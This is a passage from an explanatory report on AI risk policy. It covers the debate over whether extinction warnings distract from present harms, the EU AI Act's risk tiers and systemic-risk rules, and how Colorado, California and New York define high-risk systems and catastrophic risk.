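The compromise was less even in the declaration's plans. On bias and privacy, the governments welcomed work that other bodies were already doing. Their own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of "frontier AI risk" and develop policies to deal with it. Kak, who described herself as one of "woefully few" voices from civil society in the room, asked whose safety the governments meant. She warned that looking to the frontier should not give existing products "a clean chit". She also worried about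 the power of the few companies that control the chips, data and cloud computing needed for large models, a danger that fits neither category on the summit's agenda.

### The distraction argument

Much of this criticism relied on the same argument, which has four steps:

1. Attention is limited. Legislators, journalists and the public can deal with only so many problems at once.
2. Talk of extinction takes up much of the attention that AI receives.
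3. Less is left for regulating products already in use, such as software that scores job or loan applicants.
4. The companies that make those products gain, because they face weaker or later rules.

The first three steps require no bad faith. Even the fourth does not require a plan, since a company can benefit from a distraction it did not create. Critics often combined these steps. For example, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Bender wrote that company laboratories use terms such as "existential risk" to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. As evidence, they cited the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to President Biden that summer, which they called "toothless".

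Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, examined the distraction argument in late 2023. In *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023), he complained that people on both sides asserted their view without checking it. The best explanation he found of how the distraction might work came from an article in the magazine Noema, which argued that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so public attention clusters. Grunewald accepted this but didn't think it showed that attention to extinction comes at the expense of current harms. The time people spend on extinction could come from subjects unrelated to AI. Or a frightening headline about superintelligence might lead someone to read about biased software for the first time, in which case attention to one concern would increase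 attention to the other.

The fourth step has a different problem, which is that some of the people who made the distraction argument ran AI companies. Grunewald quotes Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who worried in November 2023 that speculative predictions might crowd out "proximate challenges". Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction "an absurd use of our time". Meta's leaders had not signed the May statement. Warnings about extinction could lead to limits on powerful models that companies like these would have to obey, so the companies had a financial reason to dismiss the warnings. Commercial interest can explain statements on both sides, so it is poor evidence for either.

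### A comparison with the tobacco industry

A sharp recent version of the argument comes from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that monitors automated decisions. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, begins with a December 1953 meeting where American cigarette executives, faced with evidence that smoking was dangerous, decided to call for more research. Other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a new way to reach the same goal. They talk about a much larger future harm instead of disputing the evidence of present harm. This makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the people who build AI can control it.

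As evidence, he cites the events of 2023, when European politicians were negotiating the AI Act. Until recently, policymakers had used "AI risks" to mean proven problems. Then executives called for a moratorium that none of them observed. In September, von der Leyen repeated the language of the May statement and moments later praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the Act.

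The comparison explains why a company would advertise its product as a threat to civilisation, which puzzles many people. A cigarette maker who did so would have invited a ban. But a warning about future models does a company little harm today, and it may even impress investors. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how powerful the story was and used it than that they conspired.

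His evidence is weaker on who started it. He attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it. The center later co-drafted a California bill that would have made developers legally liable, which seems inconsistent with trying to shield them from regulation. The idea was also much older than the chatbot industry it was said to protect. Yudkowsky was writing about catastrophe from AI in 2006.

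The broken moratorium is weaker evidence than it seems, because the pause letter had asked for a pause that included "all key actors", and a company that stopped alone would only have fallen behind. Several of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed blamed such competition for the speed of development. The order of events in Brussels cannot show that von der Leyen changed her mind about regulation because of concerns about extinction, since companies and governments were also pressing for lighter rules on economic grounds. Kayser-Bril's account is most convincing as a description of how companies could profit from a fear that other people had spread.

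### Separating the risk from its politics

Sætra and Danaher thought the two sides were often answering different questions. One was how likely a danger is and how bad it would be, and the other was what happens when people talk about it, including who gains influence and which laws get delayed. A person can think extinction is a serious danger and still object when a company cites the danger to avoid regulation, or think extinction very unlikely and see no damage in discussing it. Bryson's charge of regulatory interference, even if true, would not be evidence of how dangerous advanced AI is.

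For the first question, they recommended the methods of corporate risk management. They drew a risk matrix, a chart that sorts dangers by likelihood and impact. As an illustration, they put runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at very high likelihood and lower impact. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year while also preparing for a future in which its whole business may be unacceptable, and its board wouldn't call either task a distraction from the other. Society could likewise address discrimination now and take proportionate steps against extinction. It could even acknowledge the danger of extinction and decide to tolerate it for now.

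So two academics were proposing to use tools from corporate risk management to settle a quarrel between people who used "AI risk" in the fairness sense and people who used it in the catastrophic sense. These tools have limits for AI. A chemical company has a board that can decide how much to spend on each danger, but no one has that authority over AI. The two sides also disagreed about where extinction belonged on the chart. Sætra and Danaher admitted that some people would refuse to fill in a matrix because they see the choice of risks as political. Bender had said that people worried about extinction were "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and Gebru traced some of the first group's ideas to eugenics.

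### Experiments with headlines

The second and third steps of the distraction argument are claims about cause and effect, so researchers can test them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

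In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how significant each would be.

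The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant by chance, so the table's verdicts use their figures corrected for multiple testing.

| What people rated | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28, significant | +0.25, significant |
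| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (*p* = 0.051). The effect did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

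These results are good evidence against one version of the argument, in which a reader who sees a story about extinction stops caring about bias, but much weaker evidence about the rest. Participants could give every danger a ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence cannot spend the same morning on credit scoring. The control group also read nothing, so the experiments measured the effect of adding extinction stories to a person's reading, while critics fear that editors run those stories in place of others. And by February 2024 such headlines had already been appearing for a year, so they may have affected participants before the first experiment began.

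Above all, the experiments measured survey answers, not legislative time or lobbying. If an executive used a meeting with a minister to discuss superintelligence and the minister then dropped a rule on hiring software, an opinion poll would not detect it. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks did "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, went further and cited the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

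Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy, cast doubt on the second step in another way. They argue that extinction campaigns have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. In their study, concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction may hold the public's attention less firmly than critics feared, though it could still hold ministers' attention.

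### Searches and summits

Grunewald looked for evidence of distraction in Google search data rather than surveys. Using data from January 2022 onwards, he estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches about other subjects, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3 and interest in copyright fell by 0.3.

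Among the present harms he examined, Grunewald named copyright as the only possible case of distraction. But in his table, searches for "AI ethics" also fell slightly, by 0.1, with a confidence interval of −0.24 to −0.02. Searches for both subjects were nonetheless higher after the spring of 2023 than before, and Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, another prominent critic, gained Twitter followers faster around that time. However, ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI, and Grunewald accepted that his model had probably left out other influences. The figures are consistent with each concern helping the other, but also with general interest in AI raising both.

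Political agendas are closer to what the critics had in mind, and the evidence on them is mixed. Three of the four discussions of risk at Bletchley covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. Grunewald conceded that this was some evidence of crowding out, but argued that an international meeting should concentrate on dangers that are necessarily global, just as an environmental summit is more likely to discuss the climate than litter. That defence works for an engineered pandemic but less well for biased software, which also crosses borders because a handful of companies sell the same models all over the world.

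In Washington, talk of extinction did not push other subjects aside. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and between June and November members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. But introducing a bill is easy, and these examples cannot show what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would compare how much committee time and lobbying each subject received before and after the spring of 2023.

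Grunewald eventually concluded that the question mattered little, arguing that people would stop debating distraction if they agreed on how large each danger was. Such agreement would settle only the first of Sætra and Danaher's two questions. Two people could agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree about whether Altman had signed the statement to warn the public or to keep European regulators away from his products.

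## What do the risk tiers of the EU AI Act measure?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, puts stricter rules on AI that lawmakers consider riskier. They began with a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, where the main concern was harm to the people affected. After ChatGPT appeared, they added separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, where the concerns also include weapons and loss of human control. The Act therefore covers the fairness sense of "AI risk" and part of the catastrophic sense, and it sorts the first by how a system is used and the second by how capable a model is.

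### From product safety to a pyramid

Much of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) works like EU product-safety law, and Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, describes it as essentially a product-safety law. Before a company sells a toy or a lift, it has to show that the product meets basic safety requirements. Technical standards set out the details of those requirements, an outside body sometimes checks the product, and the product then carries a "CE" mark. The Act follows this system for high-risk AI.

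Product-safety law deals mainly with physical injuries. An inspector can test whether a small child could choke on a toy's button eye, but people may not agree on what a test of fairness should measure, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

The idea of tiers came partly from Germany. In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, an expert group that advised the German government, proposed a pyramid with five levels. A system's level would depend on its potential for harm, meaning the likelihood and severity of that harm. Systems at the lowest level would face no special rules. Higher levels would bring transparency duties, then approval before use, then continuous supervision, and at the highest level a full or partial ban.

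The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, mentioned this pyramid in its White Paper of February 2020 but suggested only two levels, high-risk and everything else. An application would generally be high-risk if serious problems were likely both in its sector, such as health care, and from its particular use. A hospital's appointment system would not qualify, because a fault in it would rarely hurt anyone. Recruitment software would always be considered high-risk, whatever the sector.

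The Commission's proposal of April 2021 replaced this test with a list of high-risk uses. It also restored the pyramid's other levels, with bans above the high-risk level and lighter duties below it. The 2024 Act kept this structure.

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; predicting crimes from a person's profile alone | A ban |
| High-risk systems | AI safety parts in medical devices; software for hiring or credit scoring | Risk management, data checks, records and human oversight |
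| Transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must be able to find out that they are dealing with AI |
| Everything else | Spam filters; computer games | Few or no new duties |

Most AI applications fall into the lower tiers. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the "vast majority" face minimal rules or none. The tiers overlap, which a pyramid cannot show. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is a high-risk system, and its provider must also make sure applicants know they are talking to a machine.

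### The definition of risk and the list of uses

The 2021 proposal did not define "risk". The European Parliament's negotiating text, reproduced by the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, added a definition. It also defined "significant risk" by the risk's severity, intensity, probability and duration and by whom it could affect. The final law includes the definition of "risk" but not that of "significant risk".

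*Article 3* of the Act defines risk as a "combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and its severity. The wording is close to that of ISO/IEC Guide 51, but the Act covers more kinds of harm. Under its recitals, or introductory paragraphs, harm may be "material or immaterial", including psychological, societal or economic harm. A wrongly refused loan therefore counts, but a fine for the lender does not, because the Act aims to protect the public. A company cannot comply just by listing threats to its own objectives, as it might under ISO 31000.

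The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but classifying a system as high-risk doesn't require calculating either. Article 6 provides two routes into the tier. One is for AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The other is for uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing and migration. The lender's credit model from the earlier examples would be high-risk because Annex III includes software that scores people's creditworthiness.

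Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points out that the Act lists the ways a system can qualify as "high-risk" but never defines the term in general.

The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't account for how often a tool makes mistakes or how many people it affects. For example, one hypothetical CV-screening tool wrongly rejects 1% of good applicants, and a small firm uses it on 200 of them a year. Another wrongly rejects 20% and screens two million good applicants a year. On average, the first would wrongly reject 2 people a year and the second 400,000, but both tools are in the same tier.

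The probability of harm matters at other stages. Lawmakers presumably considered it when they chose the listed uses, and the Commission must consider both the likelihood and the severity of harm before it adds new ones. Once a system is in the high-risk tier, its provider (the organisation that develops it or sells it under its own name) must estimate the risks and reduce them. The list therefore reflects lawmakers' judgement about a whole type of use, and a job applicant can learn little from it about the particular tool that will read their CV.

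### The Article 6(3) exemption

Many tools used in a sensitive area do something trivial. Article 6(3) therefore exempts a system in Annex III if it does not pose a "significant risk of harm" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be intended for one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- finding patterns in earlier human decisions, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
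- preparing for an assessment that Annex III covers

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it fits one of these descriptions. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will perform at work.

This exemption is the closest the Act comes to a test of how risky a particular system is, but it depends on the phrase "significant risk", which Parliament tried to define and the final law leaves undefined. The provider first decides whether its own product qualifies. It must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request.

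The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2, 2026. It released the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment in May. The draft describes the high-risk category as limited to systems that pose a significant risk to health and safety or could harm fundamental rights.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells software that has learned from past hiring decisions. It scores each job application from 0 to 100 and shows recruiters the best 20. The Commission's checklist, *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, suggests how to classify it:

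1. Is it an AI system? Yes, because it has learned from data how to produce scores.
2. What is it for? The answer depends on the provider's own instructions and sales materials. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* warns that a disclaimer will not help if customers are realistically going to use the software for a high-risk purpose.
3. Is it part of a regulated product, such as a medical device? No.
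4. Is the use in Annex III? Yes. As Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted* explains, the annex includes software to "analyse and filter job applications".
5. Does the exemption apply? No, because the scores influence who gets an interview and the software profiles applicants.

The tool is therefore high-risk, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Human involvement alone does not change the classification, according to *Employment Spotlight* by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

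Suppose the company sells a simpler version that copies each applicant's degrees and previous jobs into a database for recruiters to search. The Commission's page of examples, *Employment*, treats such a tool as exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. But if the software often fails to recognise foreign degrees, recruiters who search for graduates will miss good applicants without knowing it. Few people would call that trivial, so a provider that relies on the exemption should probably test for it.

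In the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring is also exempt. Software that helps applicants tailor their CVs is outside the hiring category because employers do not control it.

The provider of the scoring tool has many more duties. It must examine its training data for bias, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. If it ignores these duties, it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). A fine that large gives the company a reason to list harm to applicants in its risk register.

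### "Systemic risk" and general-purpose models

ChatGPT did not fit a law based on intended uses. The model behind it could write poems, summarise a contract or rank job applicants, and its developer could not know in advance how customers would use it. According to Carey, ChatGPT changed the negotiations when it appeared almost two years after the Commission's proposal. Lawmakers responded with a second set of rules, which apply to models regardless of their use.

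Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, with some exceptions for open-source models. European Commission (2025) guidelines also list a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content among providers' duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

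The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models.

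In finance, "systemic risk" has a different meaning: the risk that a whole system breaks down. If every large bank used the same credit model and it failed in a recession, many banks might collapse together. A financial regulator would call this a systemic risk, but it would not count as one under the AI Act, because a credit model is not a general-purpose model. For the same reason, a simple CV-screening tool used by every employer in a country would not pose a "systemic risk" under the Act, even if it shut the same people out of every job.

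Recital 110 gives examples of the risks lawmakers had in mind, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also lists bias, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, so it includes concerns from both sides of the 2023 dispute. The recital does not mention extinction. It describes a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community, and a disaster of that size would count as local in Bostrom's scheme.

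Researchers have interpreted the category even more broadly. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic documents for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) and found 13 categories of systemic risk, including discrimination, loss of control, environmental damage and harm to animals. The list is broad partly because they searched for terms such as "existential risk" and "societal harm" as well as "systemic risk". They also recorded which risks the literature discussed without judging whether any was plausible.

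### The computing threshold

A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This test compares a model with other models and does not measure how dangerous it is. A European Commission question-and-answer page from December 2024, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says that which models belong in the class may change as the technology improves and society adapts.

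Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses the amount of computation used in training as a substitute. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers). At a trillion operations per second, reaching that threshold would take more than 300,000 years.

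A common approximation for the computing used in training is six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For an invented model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵

This is three times the threshold, so the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same data would use 6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold. Under Recital 111, companies have to count the operations used for later fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data as well as those used in the main training run.

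Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not create systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on factors like its number of users.

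A company can estimate computing power before training ends, and computing power is much harder to argue about than danger, but it is a poor guide to harm. A provider could make its model safer without reducing the computing used to train it, and better methods may let a smaller model match the abilities of an older, larger one. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. In the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, it was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

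### Four named risks

The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign. For models with systemic risk, the code names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
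- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. Under the final code, companies must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is no longer on the list of risks they must always assess. So although Recital 110 mixes the fairness and catastrophic senses of "AI risk", the code's compulsory list is much closer to the catastrophic one.

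Lawmakers can reasonably reply that the high-risk tier already covers discrimination. A model affects who gets a job only when somebody builds a hiring tool with it, and that tool would be high-risk. If the company with the hypothetical model sold such a tool, it would have to follow both sets of rules, assessing the model for loss of control and the tool for unfairness.

However, Carey finds a gap between the two sets of rules. A system built on a powerful model may cause widespread harm in a use that Annex III omits. A chatbot that millions of people rely on for companionship might be an example. Its provider would have transparency duties but usually none of the duties for high-risk systems, and the company that trained the model might not be able to see how people were using it.

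Carey also objects that the Act lets companies decide much of what systemic risk means in practice, since they assess their own models. Companies that sign the code can use it to help show that they comply with the law, and those that don't sign have to show it some other way. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

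### Is the Act really based on risk?

*Between Risk Management and Proportionality* (Mahler, 2022) examined the 2021 proposal for the Act. As its title suggests, "risk-based" can refer to two things. Risk management means estimating particular dangers and dealing with them, while proportionality means that a law should not impose a heavier burden than its purpose justifies. The tiers are mostly about proportionality, because they set the burden for each type of use. Risk management begins only after a system has entered the high-risk tier.

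The title of De Cooman's (2022) article on the proposal, *Humpty Dumpty and High-Risk AI Systems*, refers to the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who insists that a word means whatever he chooses it to mean. Lawmakers can be accused of using "high-risk" the same way, since a system is high-risk if they have put its use on the list.

In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) supports regulating AI by risk but argues that important parts of the Act do not do so. He says lawmakers relied on little empirical evidence, used broad fixed categories and did not properly weigh a system's risks against its benefits. A hiring tool that was less biased than the recruiters it replaced would still be classed as high-risk. Ebers thinks the Commission can correct much of this through guidelines and later changes to the list of high-risk uses.

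Fixed categories have practical advantages. A company can read Annex III before it builds anything and see which uses are listed as high-risk. If the tier depended on a measured probability, the measurement would usually come from the company that wanted a lower tier. The criticism is still correct about the name, because "high-risk" sounds like the result of a measurement, and people may wrongly infer that a tool outside the tier is safe.

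### Risk as a way to build a market

In *European artificial intelligence "trusted throughout the world"*, Paul (2023) draws on documents and expert interviews to argue that the idea of risk appealed to the Commission because it helped build a competitive European market. By banning a few uses and promising to control others tightly, the Commission could present the rest of European AI as trustworthy.

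The text of the Act gives this view some support. Its first recital lists improving "the functioning of the internal market" as a purpose of the law, alongside protecting people, and the second includes the aim of making the EU a leader in adopting trustworthy AI. The definition of systemic risk also refers to an impact on the "Union market". But the EU can pass laws only where its treaties allow it, and the Act rests mainly on its power to harmonise the rules of the single market. Lawmakers who cared only about discrimination would therefore probably have used much of the same language.

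### Can a fundamental right be at risk?

Kusche (2024) observes in *Possible harms of artificial intelligence and the EU AI act* that the Act treats fundamental rights as legal rights and as values, but also as things that AI puts at risk. Kusche argues that trying to describe every possible harm in terms of rights leads to contradictions and lets politicians and standards bodies decide what is high-risk without considering rights systematically.

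The difficulty is clearest when a provider has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. An engineer can accept that a machine will injure someone once in a million hours of use. The lender's improved model still wrongly refuses 1,700 people, and if these errors are random, the lender might defend them as the best it can do. But if it refused even 17 of those people because of their ethnicity, it would have broken the law 17 times, however low the expected harm.

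Researchers have tried to reconcile the two approaches. KASTEL's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a project with Carnegie Mellon University, describes the difficulty of applying a term that implies numbers to rights that call for qualitative judgement. Its framework also considers companies' legitimate aims and the cost of regulation. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* borrows a test from safety engineering that requires a company to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

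These proposals work better for some rights than for others. Courts already balance privacy against other interests, and they may allow a rule that disadvantages one group if it serves a legitimate aim and no milder rule would achieve it. In such cases, knowing the size of the harm helps a judge. But courts do not ask whether deliberate racial discrimination was rare. Kusche's objection is therefore strongest for rights that allow no balancing, and a single score for "risk to fundamental rights" would hide this difference.

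The Act is also weak on compensation, a problem Kaminski warned about in risk regulation generally. It does not itself entitle rejected applicants to payment, though it leaves their existing rights to damages in place.

### What applies after the Digital Omnibus?

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to July 27, 2026.

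| Rules | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| New bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

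The omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, and the National Law Review confirms that the systemic-risk obligations continue as planned. The original Act had already given models released before August 2025 two extra years to comply, and the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models only from August 2, 2026. The companies that build these models did get one small concession. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, says that generative systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output as artificial.

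As a result, a company with a very large model already has to assess the risk of losing control of it, while a company that sells CV-screening software has until December 2027 to meet the Act's requirements on bias. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for general-purpose models depended less on either, since they had a code of practice and the Commission enforces them itself. Critics who thought that talk of catastrophe would delay action on present harms might see the later deadline as proof, but lawmakers had not lost interest in those harms, since they also used the omnibus to ban "nudification" apps.

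The delay may matter for longer than 16 months. If a company puts a CV-screening tool on the market before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it makes significant changes. Tools intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. Until then, a person wrongly rejected by such a tool has to rely on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws.

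## How did other governments separate catastrophe from discrimination?

The EU covered discrimination and loss of control in one law, while American states mostly wrote laws about one or the other. In 2024 Colorado passed an act about discriminatory decisions, and California's legislature passed a bill about mass casualties. Colorado's lawmakers wrote about "high-risk" systems, while California's wrote first about "critical harm" and later about "catastrophic risk". Very few events would fall under both states' definitions.

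### Colorado's "high-risk" systems

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a high-risk system as one that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making it. Such a decision was one that materially affected whether, or on what terms, a person got a job, a loan, insurance, housing, health care, education, legal help or an essential government service. The definition set no threshold for deaths, financial losses or error rate, so the credit model from the earlier examples would have been high-risk even if it were very accurate.

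The Act was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. If the lender's model wrongly refused 2,000 good applicants purely at random, that would not count as algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the Act as modelled on the EU's framework, "albeit with a narrower conception of risks".

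Companies had to take reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of such discrimination, using methods from corporate risk management. A company that used a high-risk system needed a risk management programme, which the state would judge partly against NIST's framework or a similar standard. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a bank would comply automatically if its supervisors already examined it under suitable guidance on high-risk systems. SR 11-7 might not have qualified, since supervisors wrote it mainly to protect banks from their own models.

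Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026, then repealed it before it applied to anyone.

### From "critical harm" to "catastrophic risk"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train, as well as some expensive modified versions. Its operations threshold was ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The hypothetical model in the previous section, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would be subject to the European rules but not to this bill.

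"Critical harm" meant one of the following, if a covered model caused it or materially helped to cause it:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with little human oversight, if a person who did the same would be committing a serious crime
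- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass". It excluded harm from information a model provided if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in "high-risk environments" or for critical decisions. In effect, he wanted a bill about catastrophe to include the kind of test that Colorado had just adopted.

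Newsom then convened a working group, and a second bill followed its recommendations. An analysis for the California Assembly called this bill "much narrower than its predecessor", with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It still covers models based on the amount of computing used to train them, so it did not address his objection about how people use them.

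The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, replaced "critical harm" with "catastrophic risk". It defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

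Fifty people is a low threshold by the standards of the extinction debate. In the expert survey described earlier, 51 deaths would not have counted as "catastrophic", a word it used for a death toll in the millions. Under SB 53, 51 serious injuries would be enough, even if nobody died. One LessWrong user had suspected that "catastrophic risk" might soon refer to events that kill dozens of people, as it now does in California law. The low threshold makes the law more useful, because a developer that prepares only for extinction could overlook a chemical attack on a train station.

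The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December but wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Developers now have to publish a framework for dealing with "catastrophic risk" rather than a protocol against "critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments also lowered the threshold from 100 people to California's "more than 50".

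According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments also defined large developers by revenue instead of computing and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The lower amount is trivial for the largest AI companies.

| Law | Threshold | Who is covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
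| Colorado's 2024 Act | No deaths or dollars; any consequential decision | Developers and users of high-risk systems, with some exemptions | Repealed before it applied |
| California's SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" (no number), or $500 million for some harms | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 1, 2026 |
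| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53, for models developed or operating in New York | Signed; applies from January 1, 2027 |

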